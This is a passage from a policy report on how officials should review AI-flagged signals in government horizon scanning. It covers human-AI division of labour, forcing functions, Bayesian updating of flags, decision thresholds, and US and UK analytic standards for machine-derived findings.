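At 0.81, for example, the AI alone is right 81% of the time, and people who see its estimate are right 79% of the time. Under the rule in this experiment, the AI judged every statement that it rated below 33% or above 69%, and people judged the rest.

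About 2,000 other people then tried five policies, which the table compares with using the AI alone:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People who see a simplified, three-level version of it | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people without AI for the rest | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people with AI for the rest | 74.9% |

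When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the others made no significant difference. Dividing the cases also saved time, with people spending an average of about 20 seconds per statement across all statements, compared with 45 when they judged every statement with the AI's help.

People under-used the AI mainly because they overrated their own information. When they called a statement definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Professionals may differ, since an earlier study that Agarwal worked on found that radiologists gave AI too little weight but did not overrate themselves.

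People also made less effort when the AI's ratings were more certain, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. But this made their own information only slightly less accurate, mostly for statements the AI rated as false.

#### Untested scores and costly errors

The researchers had about 42,000 statements with known answers, but a scanning unit might have only 20 warnings with known outcomes. If the software rated all 20 at 95% and 19 came true, the actual rate for such warnings could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. Suppose it is 75%, and reviewers would judge such warnings correctly 80% of the time. If the software decided 1,000 of them, the office would expect 50 errors but get 250, while the reviewers would have made 200.

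The experiment also treated all errors as equally bad. Suppose a system gives an item a 2% chance of being a real signal. Discarding such items will be right 98% of the time. But if missing a real signal does as much harm as wasting 500 hours of work, discarding the item does as much harm on average as wasting ten hours, and checking it would take only half an hour. Agarwal and colleagues' method can handle goals other than accuracy, but someone must first quantify the harm of a missed signal, which is hard to do for a coup or an epidemic.

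The statements were also politically neutral, and participants had no reason to prefer one answer. By contrast, a desk officer who has spent years arguing that a government is stable may prefer findings that support that view.

Scanning units already let software make most of the high-confidence decisions. Britain's Discovery system classifies most of the articles it sorts as unimportant. The experiment supports this division of work only if someone has tested the scores of the discarded articles.

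### Judging first and forced reflection

A reviewer could read a report and write down how likely it is to matter before seeing the software's score. Judging first may be one reason people in the aircraft experiments followed relatively few wrong recommendations.

Asking people to make their own judgment before they see a machine's advice is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes them think before they can accept an answer. Others delay the advice or ask people to question it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several with 199 people, who had to identify the main source of carbohydrate in a meal and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. The comparison group saw this advice with a simple explanation.

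When the AI named the wrong source of carbohydrate, people followed it 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% of the time in the comparison group. On the whole task, the figures were 26% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The forcing designs did not raise overall accuracy, and people found them more complex. People without AI did better than both groups on the cases the AI got wrong.

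Forcing designs may not raise overall accuracy because they also make people less likely to follow correct advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. They may therefore work better for checking flags about rare events, most of which are false, than for checking summaries that are nearly always accurate.

Other trials have found no benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The title of *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of how ophthalmologists view such safeguards, suggests a practical objection, that they take too much time. The study cites a 2014 controlled trial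 in emergency medicine that, according to its title, found forcing strategies ineffective at reducing diagnostic bias.

#### Questions about the machine's plan

The wording of a prompt to reviewers may affect how many errors they catch. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. The researchers planted errors in three of the five tasks. Before the final review, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third had to do both. A comparison group received no prompt.

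People prompted to look for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people prompted to imagine a different step. But neither prompt, nor the two together, did significantly better than no prompt. Participants rated the combination most helpful, so asking staff which prompt they like may not identify the most effective one.

The paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to show that prompting people to look for assumptions made them less accurate than giving them no prompt. But the model also reverses the raw results about which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have coded right and wrong answers backwards. If they did, the prompt helped more than the simple comparison suggests.

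In separate interviews with 12 people, the prompts often led participants back to source material they had skimmed or ignored. To encourage this, a scanning unit could require analysts to name one assumption behind a flag, such as that three news reports are independent, and then check it. The review form should require this step before either approval or rejection, because in *Bias in the Loop* people accepted more wrong figures when only rejections required extra work.

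#### What to do with the first judgement

An office could also combine the reviewer's first judgement with the software's. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues combined people's probability estimates with the AI's in the best way they could find. Accuracy was 75.3%, barely above the 74.9% from dividing the cases. But these people had already seen the AI's estimate, so the test does not rule out a gain from independent judgements. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that people may exaggerate if they know someone will combine their answer with a machine's. For example, a desk officer who thinks a risk is 40% likely might write 80% to pull the combined estimate up.

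Reviewers' first judgements, made before they see the machine's finding, are worth keeping. Once the outcome is known, an office can count how often reviewers abandoned a correct judgement after seeing the machine's finding, and how often they kept a wrong one when the finding was correct.

### Explanations and links to sources

Explaining how a model reached its answer helps people only slightly. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments in which people sorted cases into categories, such as true or false. Adding an explanation to the AI's advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gain was 0.28 in the weakest studies but only 0.05 in the best-conducted ones, where it could have been due to chance.

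The kind of explanation made no clear difference, whether it showed which facts had influenced the model most, gave similar past cases, or described what would have changed the answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains from AI in studies where the AI's advice came with an explanation, but those studies can differ from the others in many other ways. Many of the experiments in Haag's analysis compared the same advice with and without an explanation, so they are better evidence of the effect of explanations.

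Explanations seem to help when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Otherwise, an explanation may only add text that reviewers accept without checking.

This suggests that a link to the exact paragraph behind each claim would be more useful to a scanning unit than an explanation of the model's reasoning. Sources also made people less likely to accept wrong answers in the "Theta" experiment. Officials can follow links quickly, but links can't show whether the source is right or what the summary left out.

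### Training

In December 2025, a fake photograph showing severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster, England, appeared online after a small earthquake. The rail operator stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, delaying 32 services. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of why analysts need to recognise such images.

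In one test, 32 intelligence analysts who worked for the US government in 2024 each judged 40 photographs of people as real or AI-made, took a 30-minute course and then judged 40 more. During the course, an expert used 50 AI-made images and seven real ones to show what to look for, such as malformed hands, waxy skin and shadows that don't match. Half saw image set A before the course and set B afterwards, and the others saw the sets in the opposite order.

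Kamali and colleagues report that the course raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, from 72%. Their own published estimates suggest a smaller gain:

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% |
| Set B | 68% | 73% |

One group went from 72% on set A to 73% on set B, a gain of one point. The other went from 68% on set B to 78% on set A, a gain of ten. The reported 9 points is the difference between these gains. But both groups took the course, so subtracting one gain from the other cancels out the course's effect, and the 9 points mostly reflect set A being easier.

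Accuracy on the same images was five or six points higher after the course than before it. The gain was about eight points on AI-made images and three on real ones, which reverses Kamali and colleagues' conclusion that most of the improvement came from recognising real photographs. A separate analysis in their paper, which avoids the problem by averaging over the two orders, found that analysts became better at telling the images apart.

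Every analyst took the course, so there was no untrained control group. Some of the improvement could have come from practice on the first 40 images. The analysts were not tested again later, so it is not known whether the improvement lasted. The images came from 2024 systems, and newer systems may not make the same mistakes.

The task differs considerably from horizon scanning because half the images were fake and each one had a right answer. The course might help a reviewer reject a fake photograph of a bridge, but it would not help them notice that someone had misread a genuine photograph of tanks as preparation for war.

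Training can also make people too suspicious. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment in which training raised accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by five. General advice has a mixed record too. Tips from Facebook helped Americans recognise false news, but the benefit did not last. Another study found that searching online to check a false story could make people more likely to believe it.

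Ellison (2026) calls for broader training for analysts who use AI but don't build it, in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*. They should be able to ask which questions a tool can answer, whether the data it learned from resembles the case at hand, and whether its output is a description, a prediction or a claim about causes. Ellison also warns that people examine a result less carefully when it fits what they expected, as happened at West Midlands Police. The questions are sensible, but the essay does not test whether teaching analysts to ask them reduces errors.

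### Competing hypotheses and second opinions

Intelligence agencies also teach structured analytic techniques, set procedures for testing a conclusion. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists several explanations, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. If software flags troop movements, the list might include an invasion, an annual exercise and a software error.

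Experiments with analysts have produced disappointing results for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that might be expected to reduce automation bias because it makes people look for contrary evidence. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) gave 50 intelligence analysts an exercise in estimating probabilities. Some had just been trained in the technique and had to use it, while the others could use any method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

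The technique may work better for beginners. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional experience in analysis. Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel reported in 2019 that trained analysts did not follow all its steps, and found mixed evidence on whether it reduced confirmation bias.

None of these experiments asked analysts to check a machine's output. The technique might still help a reviewer think of an explanation the software left out, and its table of evidence lets a colleague see how the reviewer reached their conclusion. An agency that adopts it for those reasons shouldn't assume its judgements have become more accurate.

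Mandel and colleagues got much better results with simple arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging accounts for only part of this gain, but the result still supports asking for second opinions.

A second reviewer should therefore record an estimate before seeing the first reviewer's, since the large gain in the earlier worked example depended on independent judgements. A second review roughly doubles the staff time for each flag, so an office might reserve it for flags that could lead to expensive action. When two reviewers disagree sharply, finding out why may be more useful than averaging their estimates, because one of them may have read a source that the other did not.

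### Planted test items

Airport security staff look at thousands of harmless bags for every dangerous one. To keep them alert, threat image projection software sometimes adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. Staff see targets more often and get quick feedback, and managers can measure how many threats staff miss.

Laboratory experiments suggest that the timing of feedback matters. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed, but a short burst of frequent targets with full feedback worked. Afterwards, people kept a better standard for deciding whether a target was present through a period of rare targets and no feedback.

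A scanning unit could do something similar once a month. Before starting on the current flags, a reviewer might work through 20 old cases, half of them real signals, and learn the answers straight away. The cases would have to be obscure enough that the reviewer didn't remember the outcomes. This would take a morning and carry little risk, because everyone would know the items were a test.

Hiding test items among the real flags gives a better measure of everyday work, but it is riskier. A planted report of a mutiny could reach an embassy or a minister before anyone explained that it was false. The software should reveal each planted item as soon as the reviewer makes a decision, and block it from going further. Staff may also resent secret tests, especially if managers use the scores to judge individuals. With only a few planted items a month, an individual's score would mostly reflect luck.

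Reviewers can also learn what the planted errors look like instead of learning to find real ones. If every planted summary has a wrong date, they will check dates. Airport screeners know roughly what a gun looks like, but a horizon-scanning office also needs to find kinds of signal that nobody has thought of yet, which it cannot plant in a test.

### Reading what the software discarded

The procedures so far cover only items that reach a reviewer. To find omission errors, somebody has to look at the items that don't reach one. When software sorts documents for a court case, lawyers do this with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents it rejected to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

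Rare signals are hard to find by checking a random sample of discarded items. In the earlier example, the software discarded 9,782 items, including two real signals. A reviewer who read 500 of these at random would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one signal, and would need to read nearly 2,900 to have an even chance.

A unit is more likely to catch missed signals if it reads the items that scored just below the threshold. Suppose one of the two missed signals is among the 500 highest-scoring rejects. A reviewer who read all 500 would see it, and at a minute each this would take about a day. But a signal that the software had completely misclassified, such as a report in a language it processes poorly, would score too low to be in that group. The unit therefore also needs to read a random sample of the remaining rejects, even though it will find nothing there in most months.

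The samples are more informative when the unit pools them. In this example, someone who reads 500 random rejects a month can expect to find about one missed signal a year, assuming they recognise it. That is too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but enough to show a developer what kind of item the software overlooks.

Another approach is to check the software against signals that people found without it. Suppose analysts and embassies kept their own list and, over a year, ten items on it proved important. If the software had flagged eight of them, its estimated detection rate would be 80%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The list takes little work to keep. Its main weakness is that people and software may miss the same things. If neither covers the local-language press in a remote province, signals from there will not be on the list,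 and the software's detection rate will look higher than it is.

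## How can an official substantiate a flagged signal before acting?

How much evidence a reviewer should gather before the ministry acts on a flagged signal depends on what the ministry might do. It needs very little evidence to send a question to an embassy, but a lot to issue a public warning.

In this section's invented example, a foreign ministry's scanning tool flags that a country called Karsia is preparing to ban exports of antimony, a metal used in flame retardants and batteries. The flag consists of a language model's short summary and links to four news articles. The order of the checks combines published guidance for intelligence analysts and human rights investigators. No agency appears to prescribe exactly this sequence, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

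### Opening the documents

The reviewer opens all four articles and saves copies, because a publisher can edit or delete a page. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* is guidance from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) for people who investigate abuses online. For material that might end up in court, it sets a minimum standard of saving the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. Under the protocol, a screenshot or PDF may be enough for internal work.

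Three of the articles are in English and one is in Karsian. The Karsian article reports that the mines ministry wrote to companies about new rules for antimony exports from January. The model's summary called these rules a ban. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a manual for American military intelligence analysts, tells them to ask who translated a foreign report and whether the translator understands slang and has experience with the subject. Here the translator was software, possibly the same model that wrote the summary, so the reviewer asks a colleague who reads Karsian to check the key sentence. The colleague says the verb can mean either "prohibit" or "restrict".

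An official can next check when the reported events took place. An American intelligence directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, instructs analysts to give the date they opened an online source if they can't find out when it was posted. Neither date shows when the events took place. If somebody reposted a three-year-old letter last week, a tool that sorts by posting date would treat it as new. A photograph's metadata may not show the original date either, because, as OHCHR warns, platforms often convert files during upload, and the metadata then describe the new copy.

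To test whether the letter is genuine, the reviewer first checks details that anyone can look up, such as whether the signer held the stated post on the letter's date and whether the law it cites exists.

Simple checks exposed the forged documents behind the claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die*, the CIA noticed in March 2002 that the supposed sales agreement gave Wednesday as the day for a date that fell on a Friday. That October the State Department received copies of the documents and passed them to several agencies, where apparently nobody checked the names and dates. The International Atomic Energy Agency got its copies in February 2003. Within days Jacques Baute, who led its work on Iraq, ran a keyword search on Google and found that a letter dated 2000 referred to Niger's 1965 constitution, although the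 country had changed its constitution in 1999.

Some claims are also doubtful on practical grounds. State Department analysts worked out that moving the uranium would take 25 large lorries, which would have to cross at least one border and travel at least 1,000 miles to the sea. The reviewer could similarly ask whether Karsia can afford to lose the income from antimony.

### Tracing each report to its origin

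Two of the English articles cite the third, which cites the Karsian newspaper, whose reporter had a photograph of the letter. So the flag rests on one piece of evidence, though it seemed to rest on four.

Circular reporting occurs when several reports repeat one original and seem to confirm each other. In the Niger case, three CIA reports between October 2001 and March 2002 drew on information from the same foreign intelligence service. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote its own report a week after the second CIA report, without assessing whether the information was credible. The Los Angeles Times concluded that the seemingly independent reports all came from forged documents that a former Italian spy was trying to sell. An American official described "the same bad information coming in different doors". British officials maintained that they had more than one source, and a parliamentary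 report later called their analysis credible.

Some analysts found the text of the agreement convincing because it matched earlier intelligence about an Iraqi ambassador's trip to Niger in 1999. But a forger can build a false document around a real event, so a match like this is weaker evidence of authenticity than it seems.

Tracing can also miss the original, since somebody may have removed it or first shared it privately. OHCHR therefore prefers "first copy found online" to "first copy online". For the same reason, a reviewer can seldom prove that two reports have different origins, though they can often show a shared origin.

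### Grading the source and the information

Intelligence services often use the Admiralty code, which grades a report with a letter for its source and a number for its information. The definitions below are shortened from a 2003 NATO standard that Valentina Dragos posted on a research forum.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable, with a trusted record | 1 | Confirmed: it certainly comes from a different source than the existing information |
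| B | Usually reliable, with some doubt in a particular case | 2 | Probably true: it may not be independent, but earlier reports make it likely |
| C | Fairly reliable, with a short record | 3 | Possibly true: it lacks confirmation but fits the target's known behaviour |
| D | Wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: it tends to conflict with known behaviour |
| E | Unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: it contradicts earlier information or conflicts strongly with known behaviour |
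| F | A new source with no record | 6 | Nothing to compare it with |

The Karsian newspaper has usually been right, so it gets a B. Karsia has never restricted mineral exports before, so the information gets a 4. A 4 is a problem for horizon scanners because the first evidence of a real change often conflicts with how a government has behaved so far. An office that discarded everything with a 4 or 5 would lose some of the signals it most wants to find. A 1 can also mislead, because it requires a separate source, and both sources can be wrong.

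The standard requires people to judge the letter and the number independently. The Defense Intelligence Agency explains that an excellent source can pass on third-hand information, and a source with a poor record occasionally has something important.

In practice, people struggle to grade a source's reliability (the letter) separately from the information's credibility (the number). Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) cite research from 1968 in which people mostly assigned matching pairs, such as A1, B2 and C3. In one of their own experiments, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts judged information from its grades alone. They thought E1 information was more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but they rated A5 as more trustworthy. So the ranking of two reports can depend on whether analysts are asked about accuracy or trustworthiness. A reviewer can reduce the ambiguity by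 adding a sentence to the grade: "B4. The newspaper is usually reliable, but its reporter saw only a photograph of the letter."

Doubts about a source also have to affect how people use its information. In February 2003 Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, presented the American case against Iraq to the UN. According to Prados, in *The CURVEBALL Affair*, a key part of the case about biological weapons rested on a single agent, despite serious earlier doubts about his credibility.

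### Rival explanations

The reviewer then lists possible explanations for the letter. Karsia might be planning a ban, or a licensing scheme that still allows most exports. It might be threatening a ban to get more money from a foreign mining company. The letter might also be a forgery.

The next step is to find evidence that distinguishes between these explanations. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick, then a CIA analyst, calls evidence diagnostic when it is more likely to appear under one explanation than another. Zlotnick imagines a large country moving troops towards a small neighbour after weeks of threats. The move is only weak evidence of an invasion, because it is almost as likely if the large country just wants to frighten its neighbour. In Karsia, an angry speech about foreign mining companies would fit both a ban and a bargaining threat. If customs officers stopped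 issuing export permits for January, a ban would become much more likely.

The guide *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out an eight-step version of this exercise. In trials, this method did not make analysts more accurate, but it does leave a record of their reasoning. A language model can suggest further explanations, but *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* warns that these models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. The reviewer should keep the suggestions that predict something the ministry could check.

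### Asking the embassy

The ministry's embassy in Karsia may be able to find out about the permits. Its answer counts as independent evidence only if the diplomats didn't learn about the ban from the same newspaper, so the reviewer asks how they know.

The wording of a question can affect the answer. In 2001 the CIA asked French intelligence about general rumours of missing uranium, and the French confirmed that Niger's supplies were secure. In mid-2002 the CIA asked whether 500 tons had been purchased after a 1999 meeting. The Los Angeles Times reports that the French recognised these details from papers the former spy had offered them for $100,000, which their technicians had immediately judged to be forgeries. Details can therefore help another office identify a claim's origin, but a diplomat asked to confirm a ban may look mainly for evidence that it exists. The reviewer could first ask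 the embassy what it has heard about mineral exports, then send the letter.

Sometimes an official can check a signal in person. In November 2002 a caller told an American naval investigator that 20 barrels of uranium were waiting in a warehouse in Benin. An American defence attaché visited the warehouse the next month, and it appeared to contain only bales of cotton.

### Recording the result and a review date

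The Defense Intelligence Agency was still citing the naval investigator's report in June 2003, six months after the attaché's visit. A check does little good if people can keep using the report without seeing what the check found.

The agency's primer, published five years later, advises analysts to record their evaluations so that they don't forget earlier concerns or give too much weight to the newest report. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the alternative explanations and source biases an analyst considered usually don't accompany the finished document, and it proposes a searchable log of the analysis. In December 2024 the US intelligence community adopted a standard for citing open sources, including material from generative AI. According to Federal News Network, the standard explains how to describe a source's credibility and asks agencies to limit the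 sharing of unevaluated data.

For the Karsian flag, the record would include the letter, the translation problem, the grades, the rival explanations, the embassy's reply and the reviewer's estimate. It also needs a review date, because evidence gets old. Zlotnick gives the example of Soviet assurances in 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even a sincere assurance becomes weaker evidence of a government's policy each month, since governments change their minds. The reviewer might check the flag again in two weeks and on 1 February, when the new rules should be in force.

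### Updating the odds

The reviewer can combine the evidence with a form of Bayes' theorem that Zlotnick and other CIA analysts tested:

R = P × L

P is the odds that the claim is true before the new evidence, and R is the odds afterwards. L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In the earlier example, a scanning system gave the reviewer 18 true flags and 200 false ones. If the Karsian flag came from that system, the odds that it is true start at 18 to 200, a probability of about 8%. Suppose the first checks don't change those odds, because the letter looks genuine but its wording is ambiguous.

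The embassy now replies that customs officers have told a shipping agent to expect no permits for January. The reviewer thinks the embassy would hear something like this 60% of the time if a ban were coming and 12% of the time if not. The report is five times as likely if the flag is true, so the odds that the flag is true rise to 90 to 200.

Then a mining company tells the ministry the same thing. If the company heard it directly from an official in the mines ministry, its report is a second independent one. If the company heard it from the same shipping agent, it has only repeated the first report, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1.

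| Evidence | Odds, true to false | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The flag alone | 18 to 200 | 8% |
| One independent report, five times likelier if the flag is true | 90 to 200 | 31% |
| A second independent report of the same strength | 450 to 200 | 69% |
| A second report that repeats the first | 90 to 200 | 31% |
| The embassy asks and hears nothing | about 8 to 200 | 4% |

In the last row, the evidence is the embassy hearing nothing, rather than the reports. If the embassy would hear about a real ban 60% of the time, it would hear nothing 40% of the time, compared with 88% if there were no ban. Hearing nothing is therefore less than half as likely if the ban is real, so the reviewer should lower the estimated probability of a ban.

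If the company does not say where it got its information, the ratio lies somewhere between 1 and 5. At a ratio of 2, the probability would be 47%.

These figures depend on the analyst's judgement of the evidence. Two independent reports would put the probability of a ban at 45% if each were three times likelier with a ban than without one, and at 85% if each were eight times likelier. Critics told Zlotnick that analysts would never agree on exact numbers. He replied that analysts disagree anyway and that numbers make the disagreement visible. Zlotnick also cites research suggesting that people judge single pieces of evidence better than they combine them, which would be a reason to combine them by calculation.

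But arithmetic can't correct a biased reading of the evidence. In 1962 some Cuban refugees said they had seen objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything as foolish as putting missiles in Cuba might disbelieve the refugees for that reason and give their reports a ratio close to 1. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account by CIA analysts who applied the method in three studies, acknowledges many limitations and describes the results for the Middle East, the most complex case, as the least satisfying.

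### How sure is sure enough?

Whether 31% is enough depends on the action. Let *p* be the probability that the flag is true. *B* is how much better off the ministry would be for having acted if it is true, and *C* is how much worse off it would be for having acted if it is false. The ministry gains on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

Medicine uses the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a healthy patient.

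The table applies the rule to four actions the ministry could take. The point values are invented, and only the ratio between the two columns affects the threshold.

| Action | Loss if the flag is false (C) | Gain if it is true (B) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the embassy | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Quietly ask manufacturers about their stocks | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Buy an emergency stockpile | 40 | 60 | 40% |
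| Issue a public warning | 90 | 30 | 75% |

The flag alone justifies asking the embassy, because the question could give the ministry weeks to prepare and would waste only an hour or two if it proved unneeded. Even two independent reports would not justify a public warning here. A false warning could push up prices and offend Karsia, and a true one would add little if the main buyers already know.

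Circular reporting can lead a ministry to waste money on a stockpile. If the mining company only repeated the shipping agent's story, the probability is 31% and the ministry should not buy a stockpile. An official who counted the two reports as independent would put the probability at 69% and buy one.

People also differ in how much they mind each kind of mistake, so Djulbegovic and colleagues give harms an extra weight. A minister who gives double weight to the loss from a false public warning would need to be 86% sure, instead of 75%, before issuing a warning.

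The rule assumes that acting doesn't change the probability, but in diplomacy it often does. Zlotnick notes that President Kennedy publicly warned against putting missiles in Cuba partly in the hope of preventing it. A public warning about antimony might persuade Karsia to drop its plan. It might also start a rush to buy, which would show Karsia how much bargaining power it has.

### Does checking forfeit the early warning?

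A ministry that completes every check may lose the time gained from the warning. Delay can also raise how sure the ministry needs to be before acting. Suppose the price of antimony rises while officials wait for the embassy, reducing the gain from a stockpile from 60 points to 20. The ministry would then need to be 67% sure instead of 40%. If the threshold keeps rising, the ministry might never have enough evidence to act, even if it collects more every day.

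Officials can match the amount of checking to the action. A reviewer might need half an hour to open the articles and trace their origin, and can write to the embassy the same morning. One independent report is then enough to justify a quiet inquiry to manufacturers. A decision on the stockpile requires a second independent report, and a public warning requires still more evidence.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for doctors facing a similar choice. They should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. A check is therefore worth making only if some possible result would change what happens next. If a public warning were the ministry's only option, a single embassy report that could raise the probability from 8% to 31% would not be worth waiting for unless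 further evidence might follow.

Small requests can still take a lot of time in total. If the reviewer asked embassies about all 218 flags, and each answer took two hours, diplomats would spend nearly 11 working weeks on them. They would probably stop answering carefully long before they finished. The reviewer should therefore do the half-hour document check first and ask embassies only about the flags that pass it.

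Early precautions can also create misleading evidence for the signal. If a ministry quietly asks a manufacturer about antimony, the manufacturer may tell a supplier that the government is worried. Within days, a trade newsletter could report "official concern" and the tool could flag the newsletter. The reviewer would then need to recognise that the report stems from the ministry's own question.

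Checking a claim does not always take long. French intelligence confirmed in 2001 that Niger's uranium was secure, and the American ambassador judged a sale to Iraq highly unlikely more than a year before the invasion. The answers arrived early enough, but officials kept repeating the claim.

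## What should decision-makers be told about a machine-derived finding?

A minister deciding whether to stockpile antimony will probably read a page about it, and that page will leave out most of the checks made on the finding. American and British standards already govern how intelligence analysts describe their sources and uncertainty. Rules about AI are much newer, and in June 2026 the United States withdrew its most specific ones.

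### What the standards already require

Both countries tightened their standards after misjudging Iraq's weapons. A 2004 American law required someone to take charge of analytic integrity. According to the Belfer Center (2024), this led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets five general standards and nine on tradecraft. Under that directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, analysts must describe how good their sources and methods are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. (ODNI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the American agencies.)

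Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires numbered endnotes. It also provides for source descriptors, which comment on a particular source, and source summary statements, which assess the evidence as a whole. A minister who never reads endnotes might still read a summary statement and learn that all four articles about Karsia are based on one photographed letter.

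In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found that several key judgements about Iraq had not reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports that the government then created the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose Common Analytical Standards call for work that is independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely.

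Both countries also tie words for likelihood to ranges of probability. Britain calls its scale the Probability Yardstick.

| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
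| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

These words can be too broad for the decision. In the antimony example, buying a stockpile made sense if the probability was above 40%. The American term "unlikely" covers both 25% and 43%, so a minister who sees only the word can't tell whether the probability is above the threshold. The page should also give a number.

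Confidence describes how good the evidence is, and it is separate from likelihood. British analysts rate it as low, moderate or high in an Analytical Confidence Rating. The reviewer might put the chance of a Karsian ban at 31% with low confidence, since one conversation with the right official could change the estimate completely. If a model tested on hundreds of similar cases gave the same 31%, the reviewer could have more confidence in it. Under the American directive, analysts should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

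### Rules written for AI

ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. Staff remain accountable for the conclusions they draw with AI and must be able to challenge and reject its findings.

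The directive doesn't define "substantially influenced". The notification rule exempts AI that anyone can use free of charge, provided the agency has not modified it and uses it lawfully on the same terms as the public. An analyst who takes a fact from a free chatbot may therefore not have to tell readers that AI was involved, although the ordinary sourcing rules still apply. Readers can learn from a watermark that AI played a part, but not how often the system is right.

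The Biden administration's framework of October 2024 barred agencies from issuing analysis that rested solely on AI output unless they warned readers of this. It also named automation bias. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), agencies had to develop training and other processes to counter over-reliance before they used "high-impact" AI, which included AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence. They also had to test such systems in realistic conditions.

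That framework is no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum behind it and "associated guidance". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders a new policy on governing AI within 90 days, by 3 September. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, though agencies may have received one privately.

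The new memorandum calls for testing, systems that people can monitor and correct, and training that covers AI's limitations. But it does not mention automation bias or require a warning on analysis based only on AI. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

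The future of Directive 505 is unclear. ODNI wrote it partly to advance the Biden memorandum, and its risk management rules draw on the framework. The duty to notify readers doesn't depend on either document, and an amendment made under the Trump administration left it in place. But agencies must now align their AI policies with the June memorandum, so the duty could still change.

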